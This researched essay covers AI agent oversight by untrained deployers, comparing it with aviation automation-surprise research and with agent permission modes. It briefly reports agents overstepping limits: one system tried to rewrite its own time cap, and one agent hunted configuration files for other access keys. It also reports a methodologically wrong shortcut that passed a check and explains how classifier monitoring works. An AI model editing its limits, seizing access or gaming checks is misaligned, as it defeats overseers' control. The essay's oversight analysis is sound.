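# How poorly trained deployers misunderstand AI agents, and what that does to oversight

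## Who deploys AI agents, and what does overseeing one require?

An AI agent is a system that turns a goal given in plain language into steps and carries them out with tools such as files, browsers and databases. A chatbot can draft a reminder to a customer who has not paid, but an agent can also find the unpaid invoice, send the reminder from the firm's own email account and note the date in the customer's record. Organisations with little AI expertise now give agents this kind of access and rely on their own staff for oversight, which means supervising an agent closely enough to notice its failures and correct them in time. How well staff do this depends partly on what they believe about the agent. Aviation researchers identified a similar problem decades ago, called "automation surprise", in which the automation does something the pilot did not expect.

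Suppose a firm of fifteen people hires out marquees and party furniture. Its database of about 4,000 customers contains hundreds of duplicate entries. The owner subscribes to an AI agent, connects it to the database, types "clean up the customer list" and asks the office manager to keep an eye on it. The company that makes the agent is the builder, whether or not it also trained the underlying language model. The hire firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work, sets its permissions and decides who supervises it. The office manager is the overseer, the person who has to notice and correct the agent's mistakes. In a firm this size, she is probably also its main user.

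Larger organisations split the deployer's role among several people. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed a software developer whose agent came from another team. The developer thought that team had probably chosen the model too. In such organisations, the people who know how the agent is set up may never see it in use.

The instruction to "clean up" leaves several decisions open: whether two people at the same address count as one customer, which of two phone numbers survives a merge, and whether someone who last hired a marquee in 2019 is still a customer. The agent's language model interprets the goal and produces a plan, and connected tools execute it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, argues that a user of an agent hands over discretion as well as action.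 It describes a gap between goal, plan and execution. The agent can fail between goal and plan, by misreading what the owner wanted, or between plan and execution, by mishandling a badly formatted column.

### What the deployer decides

By the time the agent starts, the owner has made several decisions, perhaps without noticing all of them. The broadest is which login to give the agent. A login that can only read the customer table limits it to listing suspected duplicates, while the owner's own login lets it delete customer records and may also give it access to invoices and email. The owner also chose what instructions to give. They wrote four or five words, and could have added a short standing rule such as "never delete a record, mark it for review".

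The permission mode is a setting that determines which actions an agent may take without asking. Under a strict setting, the office manager sees an approval prompt before each change. Under a loose setting, the agent can work through all 4,000 records alone. If nobody changes the setting, the builder's default applies, so the firm has accepted a policy written for customers in general.

Backups matter because people notice some mistakes late. If the firm keeps a recent copy of the database where the agent cannot reach it, it can recover from a bad merge in an afternoon. Otherwise, someone may have to rebuild the customer list from old invoices. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite database erasures by an agent from the coding company Replit among the irreversible errors that agents have made.

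The last decision is who oversees the agent, and the owner picked the office manager because she was there. Passi and Singh want deployers to decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records, demand a rerun or contest a result. They also want this work to count as part of the job instead of being added to a full workload. An office manager who notices a wrong merge but has no authority to cut off the agent's access can only go and find the owner. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight by law.

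### Using an agent and understanding one

All of these choices rest on somebody's mental model of the agent, which is their working idea of what it does, how it works and when it fails. Researchers in human-computer interaction commonly distinguish functional models from structural ones. A functional model is knowledge of how to use the system, such as what to type, which button to press and what usually comes back. A structural model is knowledge of how the system works inside, in enough detail to predict what it will do in a situation new to the person.

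A functional model, meaning knowledge of how to use an agent, is enough for many tasks, but it is less helpful when the office manager wants to check the agent's work. If that is all she has, she will naturally ask the agent what it did and why. She will look at the records if she also knows that the agent's reply is newly generated text, produced by the same kind of process as everything else the model writes. Passi and Singh warn against treating such explanations as an audit, since they are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

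The length of a job is another example. In the summer of 2025, one developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after half an hour to an hour, an agent had built up too much context (the running stock of text it works from) and began doing things the developer had not asked for. Agents have improved since, but a person who knows about context still has a reason to split a long job into short ones before anything goes wrong, while a purely functional user would have to learn this from a bad experience.

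Passi and Singh ask for a "realistic mental model" without separating the two kinds. Their list covers controls, intended uses, how the system works, and how it fails. Nobody is proposing that an office manager learn the mathematics of language models, but it is harder to say how much she does need to know about how an agent works. The answer may well differ between jobs where the agent only reads data and jobs where it alters data.

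### Four requirements, and the trouble with a stop button

A mental model is one part of what Passi and Singh think effective oversight requires. Their framework has four components:

- **Knowledge:** the overseer understands what the agent can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the overseer can see and interpret what the agent is doing, including the intermediate steps, the assumptions and the use of tools.
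- **Control:** the overseer can direct and restrict the agent, for instance by narrowing its access to data or forbidding certain actions.
- **Timely intervention:** the overseer can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the work before errors compound.

The fourth depends on the other three, but builders tend to supply the fourth and only some of the third. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control", since the product asks permission before consequential actions and the user can interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh quote this as a statement of the view they oppose. They explain the imbalance by arguing that adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done, and that the market rewards products that finish the job smoothly.

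The office manager has a working stop button, and a counter on her screen shows the number of merged records rising from 180 to 200. To decide whether to press the button, she needs both knowledge and observation. She has to know that an agent might take a shared surname and address as proof of a duplicate, which would merge a father and son into one customer. She also has to see which records the agent is merging, and the counter does not show her. If she lacks either, she can only press the button at random, when the number looks alarming, or never. A slower agent or a more prominent button would not help much.

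During Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, researchers testing agents on routine analyses found that one had reached an acceptable answer by the wrong method. The task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to compute averages for each fly and then average those across the group, but the agent used data from a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The scientists discovered the substitution only when they reviewed the procedure, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". They were specialists examining a task they had designed, and an office manager checking a tidy-looking customer list would probably do no better.

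A full record does not by itself make an agent's work easy to check. Passi and Singh describe a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before answering, and anyone checking how they reached the answer would have had to read a 7,230-word log.

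Control can fail even when the overseer has set a limit. In 2024, Sakana AI was testing The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research, and had capped the time each experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code that imposed the cap instead of making the experiment faster. A limit doesn't reliably constrain an agent that can rewrite the file containing it. The hire firm would have a similar problem if it told its agent not to delete customers but gave it a login that permits deletion.

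Passi and Singh built the framework from earlier research, interviews and close observation of scientists at work. They did not measure whether organisations that meet all four conditions catch more failures than organisations that meet two, so the evidence for the framework is limited. But the claim that intervention depends on knowledge and observation rests mostly on logic and is unlikely to be false.

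### Before, during and after

People can oversee an agent at several points in its work, and Dhanorkar and colleagues give the most detailed account of how they do it. They interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most had seven or more years of programming experience, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. From the interviews, the researchers identified four forms of oversight.

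Oversight begins with setting limits before the agent starts work. Developers wrote standing instructions for the agent and kept "deny lists" of things it must never delete. Some spent a long time on configuration, while one used the default mode and admitted to hardly touching the settings.

The next stage is planning with the agent, which means drafting a plan together, questioning it and splitting the task into small pieces that someone can test separately. Developers did this to reduce later review and repair. They found it hard to judge how much to spell out, because an agent does not reliably fill in what a colleague would take for granted. For the hire firm, this could simply mean asking the agent to state its rule for spotting duplicates and trying that rule on twenty records.

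Most of these developers never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning as it ran, and those who looked mostly skimmed. The researchers suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small and well planned. Some developers noticed trouble through rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway often failed, and one developer had given up on it and would instead stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

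Reviewing afterwards was the form that developers discussed most. It was laborious, since they were reading work they had not written, and every fix could introduce changes elsewhere that called for another review. (Passi and Singh describe three practices instead of four, because they treat setting limits and planning together as "steering".)

These developers had shifted much of their effort to the stages before the agent acts, and that takes experience. To write a good deny list, a person has to remember or imagine what an agent might destroy. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people with less accurate mental models to have a harder time, but they interviewed no such people, so this remains an inference. The office manager may also have a harder time because programmers have automated tests and tools that show every changed line, while the office manager may have only a spreadsheet and perhaps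 a backup.

### How many organisations are in this position?

Nobody has a good count of deployers. Official statistics mostly cover AI of any kind, including much software that takes no actions. In the United States, 17% to 20% of businesses used some AI between December 2025 and early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023, and that 18% used large language models, the technology underneath agents. The ONS is still exploring how to measure "agentic workflows".

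The better recent figures on agents specifically come from the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents in at least one function, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The investor Nathan Benaich points out in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that the survey reached 1,719 people in 97 countries and weighted their answers by national economic output, so it is not a count of firms. "Smaller" here also includes companies with revenues of hundreds of millions of dollars, and the best-known firms make up very little of such a sample.

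The growth in reported use of agents has been in big companies, but untrained deployers may still be more than a marginal group. Big companies have many departments without AI expertise, and the ONS found that larger businesses were much more likely than small ones to be unsure of the extent of their own AI use. In a separate survey, 55% of British workers reported using AI for work or education, well above the share of businesses that report using it. The two figures measure different things, but the ONS suggests that some employees are using AI tools independently. An employee who connects an agent to a work mailbox makes their employer a deployer, even if the employer doesn't know. AI use also extends beyond technology firms. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) includes case studies of a mid-sized hotel, a coach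 company and a small charity that runs outdoor play.

Preparation lags behind use. Only 11% of UK businesses with ten or more employees told the ONS that more than half of their workforce had received AI-related training. That is a loose measure of readiness to oversee an agent, since an hour on writing better prompts could count as training. The ONS article doesn't report how many businesses have oversight rules. About 62% of businesses that named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to adoption were training or retraining staff, compared with about 26% of those that reported no barriers. Some of the businesses that reported no barriers presumably have the skills already, but others may not have found out yet that they lack them.

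## What did aviation learn about operators surprised by their automation?

Airline pilots get far more training than the staff of nearly any business that has just connected an AI agent to its customer list. They qualify on one type of aircraft at a time, practise emergencies in simulators and take regular tests. Flight-deck automation still surprises them, and some are unaware of which parts of it they do not understand.

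Researchers took up the problem in the 1980s, when airlines were buying aircraft whose computers could fly most of a route while pilots supervised. The most influential studies came from Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University, who researched how people use complex machines. Their *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) examined the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. Pilots type in a route, with heights and speeds along the way, and the system can then steer the aircraft, control its climb and descent, and set the engines.

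### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. For example, lifting a foot off a car's accelerator slows the car unless cruise control is on. In *Automation Surprise*, an article on the aviation website Avi-Go, University of Iowa researcher Thomas Schnell asks readers to imagine a driver who wrongly believes the cruise control is off, and then to imagine the system is ten times as complicated. The 737-300 gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude, each with its own rules.

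A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the person assumes but is wrong in the actual one. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft on which pilots used one display for two instructions. The number they entered was a rate of descent in one mode, such as 2,500 feet per minute, and the angle of the flight path in the other, such as 2.5 degrees. The two entries looked almost the same on the display. At a landing speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree path loses only about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who mistook the mode could descend about four times as fast as intended.

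Mode awareness means knowing which mode the system is in and what it will do next. Anticipating what it will do matters more on a modern aircraft because the modes change during the flight. On the 737-300, for instance, the "go-around" mode, used to abandon a landing and climb away, becomes available only once the aircraft has descended below 2,000 feet, and a pilot with good mode awareness knows this before needing the mode.

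Automation sometimes changes modes without a direct command, which is called an indirect mode change. If a pilot on the 737-300 selects a very steep climb and the airspeed leaves the permitted range, the system switches to another mode to protect the airspeed. The rate of climb may then change dramatically although nobody has touched the controls. The switch is a sensible safety feature, but a pilot who doesn't expect it will think the aircraft has stopped responding to commands.

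An indirect mode change contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the automation ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier. Pilots could select it deliberately, but it also came on if they chose a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the previous one. In Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, the pilot probably did not realise that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude, and that entering a lower one would therefore also change the mode. With the engines at idle, the automation could hold the selected speed only by descending steeply. The crew realised what had happened only ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

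### How a surprise develops

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, gave a general account of these cases. An automation surprise occurs when an operator notices the automation doing something unexpected, or not doing something expected. Before that, a gap has already formed between what the crew think the system will do and what it is set up to do. A mode error or an indirect mode change can cause this gap.

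The gap then goes unnoticed, sometimes for a long time. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover their mistake when the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, or passes the point where it should have started down. They usually do not catch it earlier from the displays, even though these show the active modes and targets. The surprise comes late, and the time left to respond depends on the aircraft's height and what it is doing.

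In one incident that 737-300 pilots reported to Sarter and Woods, a crew had programmed a cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They complied without changing the cruise altitude in the computer. Much later, the aircraft reached the displayed point for starting its descent but did not descend. While the crew worked out why, their airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When they did start the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a drop of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

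Every computer in this story worked as designed. The crew made only a small mistake, leaving an old number in place, and it had no visible effect until the descent was due. With older machines, operators usually had to do something wrong to cause trouble. Sarter and Woods point out that when automation carries out long sequences by itself, operators can cause trouble just by failing to intervene.

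Modes change most often during climb and descent, when pilots are also talking to controllers, running checklists and looking for other aircraft. Pilots who have lost track of the mode must then work out what the computer is doing when they have the least attention to spare. Earl Wiener, who studied automated cockpits for NASA, called automation "clumsy" when it saves work in quiet periods and adds it in busy ones.

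### Three conditions for surprise

According to Woods and Sarter, the potential for automation surprise is greatest when three conditions converge:

1. The automation acts without an immediately preceding command from the person.
2. The person's mental model of how the automation works in different situations has gaps.
3. The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

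Each condition can make up for another. A pilot who understands a system perfectly can predict an indirect mode change even when the display barely marks it. If the display makes the change obvious, even a pilot who understands the system poorly can catch it. And if the automation acts only on command, the pilot at least knows when to look.

Gaps in a pilot's mental model and weak feedback also sustain each other. People normally correct a wrong idea about a machine by watching what it does, but pilots of these aircraft often could not see enough to connect an odd result with its cause. They could also avoid the parts they didn't understand by keeping to a few familiar methods. Sarter and Woods argue that a pilot could therefore fly for years with a mistaken mental model without finding out.

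Most of the information was somewhere in the cockpit, but the feedback was weak because pilots had to find it on several displays and pages, combine it and work out what it implied. Some of it was conveyed by an indicator disappearing, which is easy to miss. Sarter and Woods suggested signalling mode changes by sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are already busy.

The three conditions came from surveys, training observations, simulator sessions and accident reports. The 737 studies did not vary the conditions one at a time, so they cannot establish how much each contributes or whether removing one would be enough to prevent surprises. They do show in detail how the second and third conditions look in experienced pilots.

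### What pilots got wrong in the simulator

Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Of the 19 pilots with earlier experience of a computerised cockpit, 42% reported still being surprised, compared with 72% of those without it. Pilots most often described incidents involving vertical navigation, the part of the system that calculates climbs and descents, and many said they could not picture the path it had calculated.

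The researchers then watched ten crews train for the aircraft. The crews learned the standard procedures quickly and had little trouble with the basics after the first few sessions. Their later mistakes and questions concerned how the parts of the system fit together. A pilot could correctly describe what the automatic throttle does in a normal take-off but be unable to apply that knowledge to an abandoned one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. The pilots had a good functional model of the system but an incomplete model of its structure.

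In the main experiment, 20 pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300, with an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers had designed the flight around problems from the earlier studies, and during quiet periods they asked the pilots what the system would do next.

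| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern | Fewer than 6 of 20 had any difficulty |
| How to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 16 of 20 left out disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Which two main mode indications will appear during take-off | 15 of 20 could not name both |
| At what height the go-around mode becomes available on landing | 15 of 20 did not know |
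| How to leave the automatic approach mode late in the descent | 7 of 20 knew no method, and 7 more mixed methods that work with methods that do not |
| What follows if the glideslope signal fails below 1,500 feet | About 15% knew |

The most worrying result concerns abandoned take-offs. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the engines to take-off power. If the pilot only pulls the levers back, they move forward again while the pilot is trying to stop on the runway. Only four pilots gave the right answer unprompted, and one of them was following standard procedure without knowing the reason for it.

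The glideslope is a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. When the researchers cut the simulated signal, the glideslope markings vanished from the display directly in front of the pilot. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. Poor feedback was mostly to blame, since the missing markings were the only sign of the failure, but even after noticing it, about half the pilots did not know how it would affect the automation.

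Five of the six trainees also entered a new target, such as an altitude, without switching on a mode that would pursue it, and then wondered why the aircraft had not responded. Sarter and Woods think the trainees were treating the system like a human colleague, who would take a new altitude as an instruction to go there. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had a similar difficulty with AI agents. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made the trainees' mistake, once each, so practice seems to correct this misunderstanding.

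The experienced pilots and the trainees differed greatly on only three of the tasks. Several pilots had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. The simulator exposed more and worse problems than the survey had led Sarter and Woods to expect, so they concluded that pilots tended to overestimate their understanding.

The numbers warrant caution because the pilots were few and had volunteered, and for the take-off they described what they would do instead of doing it. A pilot who forgets a step when describing a take-off might notice the levers moving in a real one and react. But the questions were not obscure, and the pilots answered them in a cockpit, without the distractions of a real emergency.

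### Newer aircraft and the limits of experience

Better automation did not end the problem. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) studied pilots of the Airbus A320, then one of the most highly automated airliners, in a simulator that reproduced complete flights. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. There also seemed to be more chances for pilots to intervene late or not at all when the system did something undesirable, possibly because the automation acted more independently and its parts were more tightly linked.

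A later study shows which parts of the automation pilots find hard to understand. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analysed 178 questionnaires that asked airline pilots to explain events in which a properly working system had done something unexpected. In the easiest case, an aircraft flew through the radio beam that marks the line of the runway because it had approached the beam at too sharp an angle, and 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. In the hardest, an aircraft missed an altitude restriction although the pilot had programmed the descent properly, and 21% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations.

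The researchers' explanation for the difference is persuasive. A pilot flying by hand would have trouble turning onto the runway line for the same reason as the automation, so knowledge of flying is enough to explain the problem. Nothing in manual flying corresponds to the hidden calculations behind a programmed descent. Just under half the pilots acceptably explained each of two cases in between. These cases involved rules of the automation that have no manual equivalent. In one, the aircraft would not turn immediately after take-off. In the other, it did not respond to a new altitude because it had already begun levelling off at the old one, and it kept climbing.

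Flight hours, years of flying, experience with automation and the source of a pilot's training did not predict who explained these events well. Experienced pilots did report fewer surprises in the 737 survey, but a pilot can learn from experience that the aircraft sometimes misses an altitude restriction, and be ready for it, without learning why. Mauro and colleagues conclude that existing training does not reliably produce a deep understanding of the automation, which bears on what training overseers of AI agents would need.

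If people understand automation best where it resembles their own work, the office manager at the hire firm will probably understand why an agent confuses two customers with the same surname, because she knows why they are hard to tell apart. She is less likely to understand why it drops an earlier instruction when its working text grows too long, because she has no comparable experience. This inference extends from pilots to a very different job, but it suggests where to look for her blind spots.

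### Two accidents

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot at the controls was an experienced captain but new to the 777. To descend faster, he selected a mode called "flight level change". But the target altitude was set to 3,000 feet, the height the plane would climb to if the crew abandoned the landing, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

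In that situation, moving the levers by hand put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode, in which it left the levers where they were and stopped controlling the airspeed. The pilot still expected it to keep the aircraft at a safe speed. The display showed "HOLD", but nobody in the cockpit understood what it meant for their approach. The target speed was 137 knots, and the aircraft slowed to little more than 100. The crew were already below 100 feet when they tried to climb away. The tail struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

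The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated, put the crew's conduct first. They had mismanaged the descent, switched off the automatic speed control without meaning to, failed to monitor the airspeed and been slow to abandon the landing. It also listed the complexity of the automatic systems as a contributing factor, and found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described them inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. (Boeing's manuals came under much heavier criticism a few years later, over the 737 MAX.)

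All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions were present. The mode changed as a side effect of another action, the pilot had a false belief about the throttle, and the only direct sign of the change was a word on a display. But the falling airspeed was also displayed. Either better knowledge of the hold mode or ordinary attention to the speed would probably have prevented this accident.

The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had a quieter and much longer surprise. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. An autopilot steered it using positions from a GPS receiver. Within about an hour, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose, and the receiver switched to "dead reckoning", which estimates a ship's position from its last known location, heading and speed. Dead reckoning does not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

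The receiver gave a brief alarm and showed small letters on its screen to mark the change. Nobody on the bridge acted on either. The autopilot was not designed to detect that the positions were now estimates, so it kept steering by them. More than 30 hours later the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost the company millions of dollars.

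The officers still checked the ship's position regularly by plotting it on a chart, and it always lay where it should. But they took the positions from the same GPS receiver, so the plots contained the same error and could not reveal it. The ship had a second, independent navigation system, and comparing the two would have exposed the error. The office manager in the hire firm would repeat the officers' mistake if she checked an agent's work by asking the agent for a summary.

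The officers also had chances to notice the problem from signs outside the ship's electronics. One officer expected to pass a certain buoy and took a radar object at about the right place for it, without seeing the buoy itself. Later signs did not change his mind. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated system, the second officer's failure to act on these signs, the company's training and the design of the system. The case supports Woods and Sarter's claim that people discover a wrong mode from its effects, and it shows how long this can take when the effects are gradual and the display looks normal.

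### How often does it happen?

Automation surprise is common among pilots and seldom dangerous. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated about three surprises per pilot per year. The surprise led to an undesired state of the aircraft in fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed. A survey of 145 airline pilots in Brazil asked specifically about mode confusion and found an average of about two cases a year, most often involving vertical navigation, which had also troubled the 737 pilots decades earlier. For a pilot who makes 300 flights a year, two or three cases would mean roughly one in every 100 to 150 flights.

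Surveys of this kind count only the surprises that pilots noticed and remember. They leave out cases in which a crew was mistaken about which mode the automation was in, but nothing revealed the mistake. Sarter and Woods suspected that surveys understate the problem for this reason, and because the situations that expose it are rare.

In 2013, a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a review of how flight crews use automation. It covered 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and observations from more than 9,000 normal flights, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. According to Avi-Go, the group found automation-related surprise in 23% of the accidents and 45% of the incidents, and selection of a wrong mode in 27% of the accidents. That is about six accidents and nine incidents involving surprise, and seven accidents involving a wrong mode. Automation surprise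 was a serious risk, but errors in flying by hand were a factor in more of the accidents, about 60%.

Many surprises end harmlessly, mainly because of the expertise of pilots and airlines, according to Woods and Sarter. Over the years, pilots and airlines had accumulated warnings, workarounds and rules against using certain features in difficult situations. Woods and Sarter paraphrase one training manager as saying, "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off." Pilots in the simulator study likewise switched from the more complex controls to simpler ones under pressure. The other reason is that an accident usually requires another contributing factor, such as tiredness, poor teamwork or an unusual approach.

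An organisation that has just started using an AI agent has had no time to build such habits. It may also have no fallback as simple as flying by hand, particularly if the agent does work that nobody on the staff could do. So the low rate of harm in aviation is poor evidence that surprises with agents will be equally harmless. On the other hand, most office mistakes threaten nobody's life, and a good backup can undo many of them. None of these studies measured surprise among untrained operators, so the comparison is an inference.

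### Human error or too much automation?

After an accident like Bangalore, one side usually blamed the crew. Woods and Sarter collected designers' reactions to evidence of trouble in the cockpit, and many designers insisted that the system had "performed as designed" and that the pilots had behaved erratically. Industry statistics seemed to support this view, because analysts found human performance failures in 70% to 75% of aviation mishaps. Some readers of these figures wanted to reduce the human role further or prescribe the pilots' every action. The other side argued that there was too much automation and that pilots should do more of the flying.

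Not all pilots took the second view. In a letter published by FlightGlobal, a pilot who had flown both conventional aircraft and the A320 acknowledged that wrong mode selections had caused many of the A320's accidents. But he blamed the airlines rather than the aircraft's design, saying they gave crews too little training in realistic flights.

Woods and Sarter reject both diagnoses, arguing that the failure lies in the coordination between person and machine rather than in either one alone. At Bangalore, the automation followed its rules, and choosing a lower altitude during a descent is ordinary. The accident came from the combination, in a cockpit that gave the pilot little help in seeing that the automation's behavior no longer matched the pilot's actions.

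They also explain why the human-error account is tempting. A reviewer who knows the outcome can pick out the one indication that mattered and ask how anybody missed it, but the crew had to pick it out from everything else without knowing there was anything to find. *Perspectives on Human Error* makes the related criticism that investigators in many industries tend to stop looking for causes when they reach the people closest to the failure.

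The description "a breakdown in coordination" is almost too broad, since it fits nearly any accident involving a person and a machine. It doesn't help anyone decide whether to spend money on displays, manuals or training. It can also soften justified criticism, such as that the Asiana crew should have watched their airspeed. The idea is more useful as a warning about remedies. If the trouble comes from a poor fit between what the automation does, what people know and what they can see, fixing one of these will often leave problems in the others. The surprises continued on the more advanced A320, which is consistent with that.

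In 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 accidentally selected go-around mode while landing at Nagoya, Japan, and the crash that followed killed 264 people. An FAA team set up to study the problem reported in 1996 that pilots often misunderstood how automation worked and when to use it, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In 2019, an Atlas Air Boeing 767 freighter plunged from about 6,000 feet into a Texas marsh, killing all three people on board. The NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water, Atlas Air Inc. Flight 3591* lists unintended activation of the same mode among the safety issues. The investigators also examined the crew's performance, how the airline had assessed the first officer, how the industry hires pilots, and what pilots of this type of aircraft had been told about the mode.

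## Do AI agents have modes, and can a deployer tell which one is active?

AI agents have modes, and builders list the main ones in a menu. If an office manager asks an agent to tidy a folder, it may write a proposal in one permission mode, repeatedly ask for her approval in another, and remove files without asking in a third. She can usually see the name of the current mode on the screen, but she can't always tell from the name what the agent will do. The agent's behaviour also depends on conditions that aren't listed in any menu.

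### The modes on the menu

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programmers that edit files and run commands. Claude in Chrome, also from Anthropic, operates a web browser, and the hire firm would be more likely to buy a browser agent like this. The Claude Code documentation, the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe roughly the same four arrangements under different names.

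| What the agent may do | Claude Code | Claude in Chrome | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and propose, but change nothing | Plan | No separate mode | Read-only, with prompts off |
| Ask before most actions | Manual | Manually approve | Read-only, with prompts on |
| Act within limits | Accept edits, Auto, Don't ask | Automatically approve | Auto |
| Act without asking | Bypass permissions | Skip all approvals | Full access |

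Several of these names would mislead a newcomer. "Don't ask" in Claude Code is a strict mode in which the software refuses anything that would otherwise need approval, so the agent never interrupts the user. "Accept edits" also lets the agent delete files in its working folder without asking. Manual mode is called "default" in the settings file, although most sessions no longer start in it. "Auto" in Codex means the agent works freely in one folder and asks the user before going beyond it. In Claude Code, it means a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the riskier actions in the user's place.

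Codex divides the mode into two settings. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent's commands can reach, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask for approval. Setting the policy to "never" is fairly safe with a read-only sandbox but dangerous with full access. An overseer who has learned about only one of the settings cannot tell which combination is active.

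Default modes have also changed. When Anthropic announced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it was an optional preview, and the product normally asked for approval of every file change and command. By November 2026, Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor started in auto mode by default. OpenAI added a similar option in April 2026, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) present in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* as an alternative to both frequent approvals and full access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the option changes who answers the agent's requests but not the agent's file and network limits. Builders have a reason for these changes, since people approve nearly all prompts, but someone who learned Claude Code before its default changed may still expect it to ask.

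Even the current default mode takes some effort to determine. The starting mode of a Claude Code session depends on the software version, the settings files, how the user launched the session, and whether auto mode is available, which Anthropic can change from its own servers. Claude in Chrome has two side panels, and "Manually approve" means something different in each. In the older panel, the user approves a plan and the agent then works independently within it, while in the newer one there is no plan and the agent asks before each action.

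A user switching modes can make the same kind of mode error as a pilot reading the cockpit display that was used for both a rate of descent and an angle. In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab during planning leaves plan mode without approving anything, but pressing it when the finished plan is awaiting an answer approves the plan. Choosing the first approval option usually also puts the session into auto mode. If the user launched a terminal session with the no-checks mode available, the software stops enforcing plan mode's restrictions. The agent is still instructed not to edit, but any edit it attempts will go through.

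### Changes that no menu shows

A click that seems to approve one action can change what an agent may do from then on. When Claude in Chrome asks to act on a website, the user can choose "Always allow actions on this site". The agent can then act there without asking again, except for a few protected actions such as downloading a file. An office manager who clicks this so that the agent can open one order in a supplier's web shop has probably also let it change other orders. In Claude Code, the prompt to approve a single command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode".

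The software can also change the mode by itself, as it can on aircraft. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. This is a sensible protection, but approving the next prompt switches auto mode back on, so an overseer who thinks she is allowing only one action is also turning off the prompts for later ones.

Instructions can disappear without any click. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text, so during a long session the software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, a step known as context compaction. Suppose the office manager began with "don't delete anything until I've looked". The classifier in auto mode treats such a sentence as a boundary, but it finds the sentence by rereading the conversation before each check. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message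 and the boundary with it. For a firm guarantee it recommends a deny rule, a setting that blocks an action in every mode. (The owner of an inbox that an agent started deleting in February 2026 blamed a loss of this kind.)

An agent's access may grow while its permission mode stays the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that failed to log in to a service and began searching the computer's configuration files for other access keys. People leave such keys on their computers for other jobs, and an agent that uses one can do more than the deployer intended.

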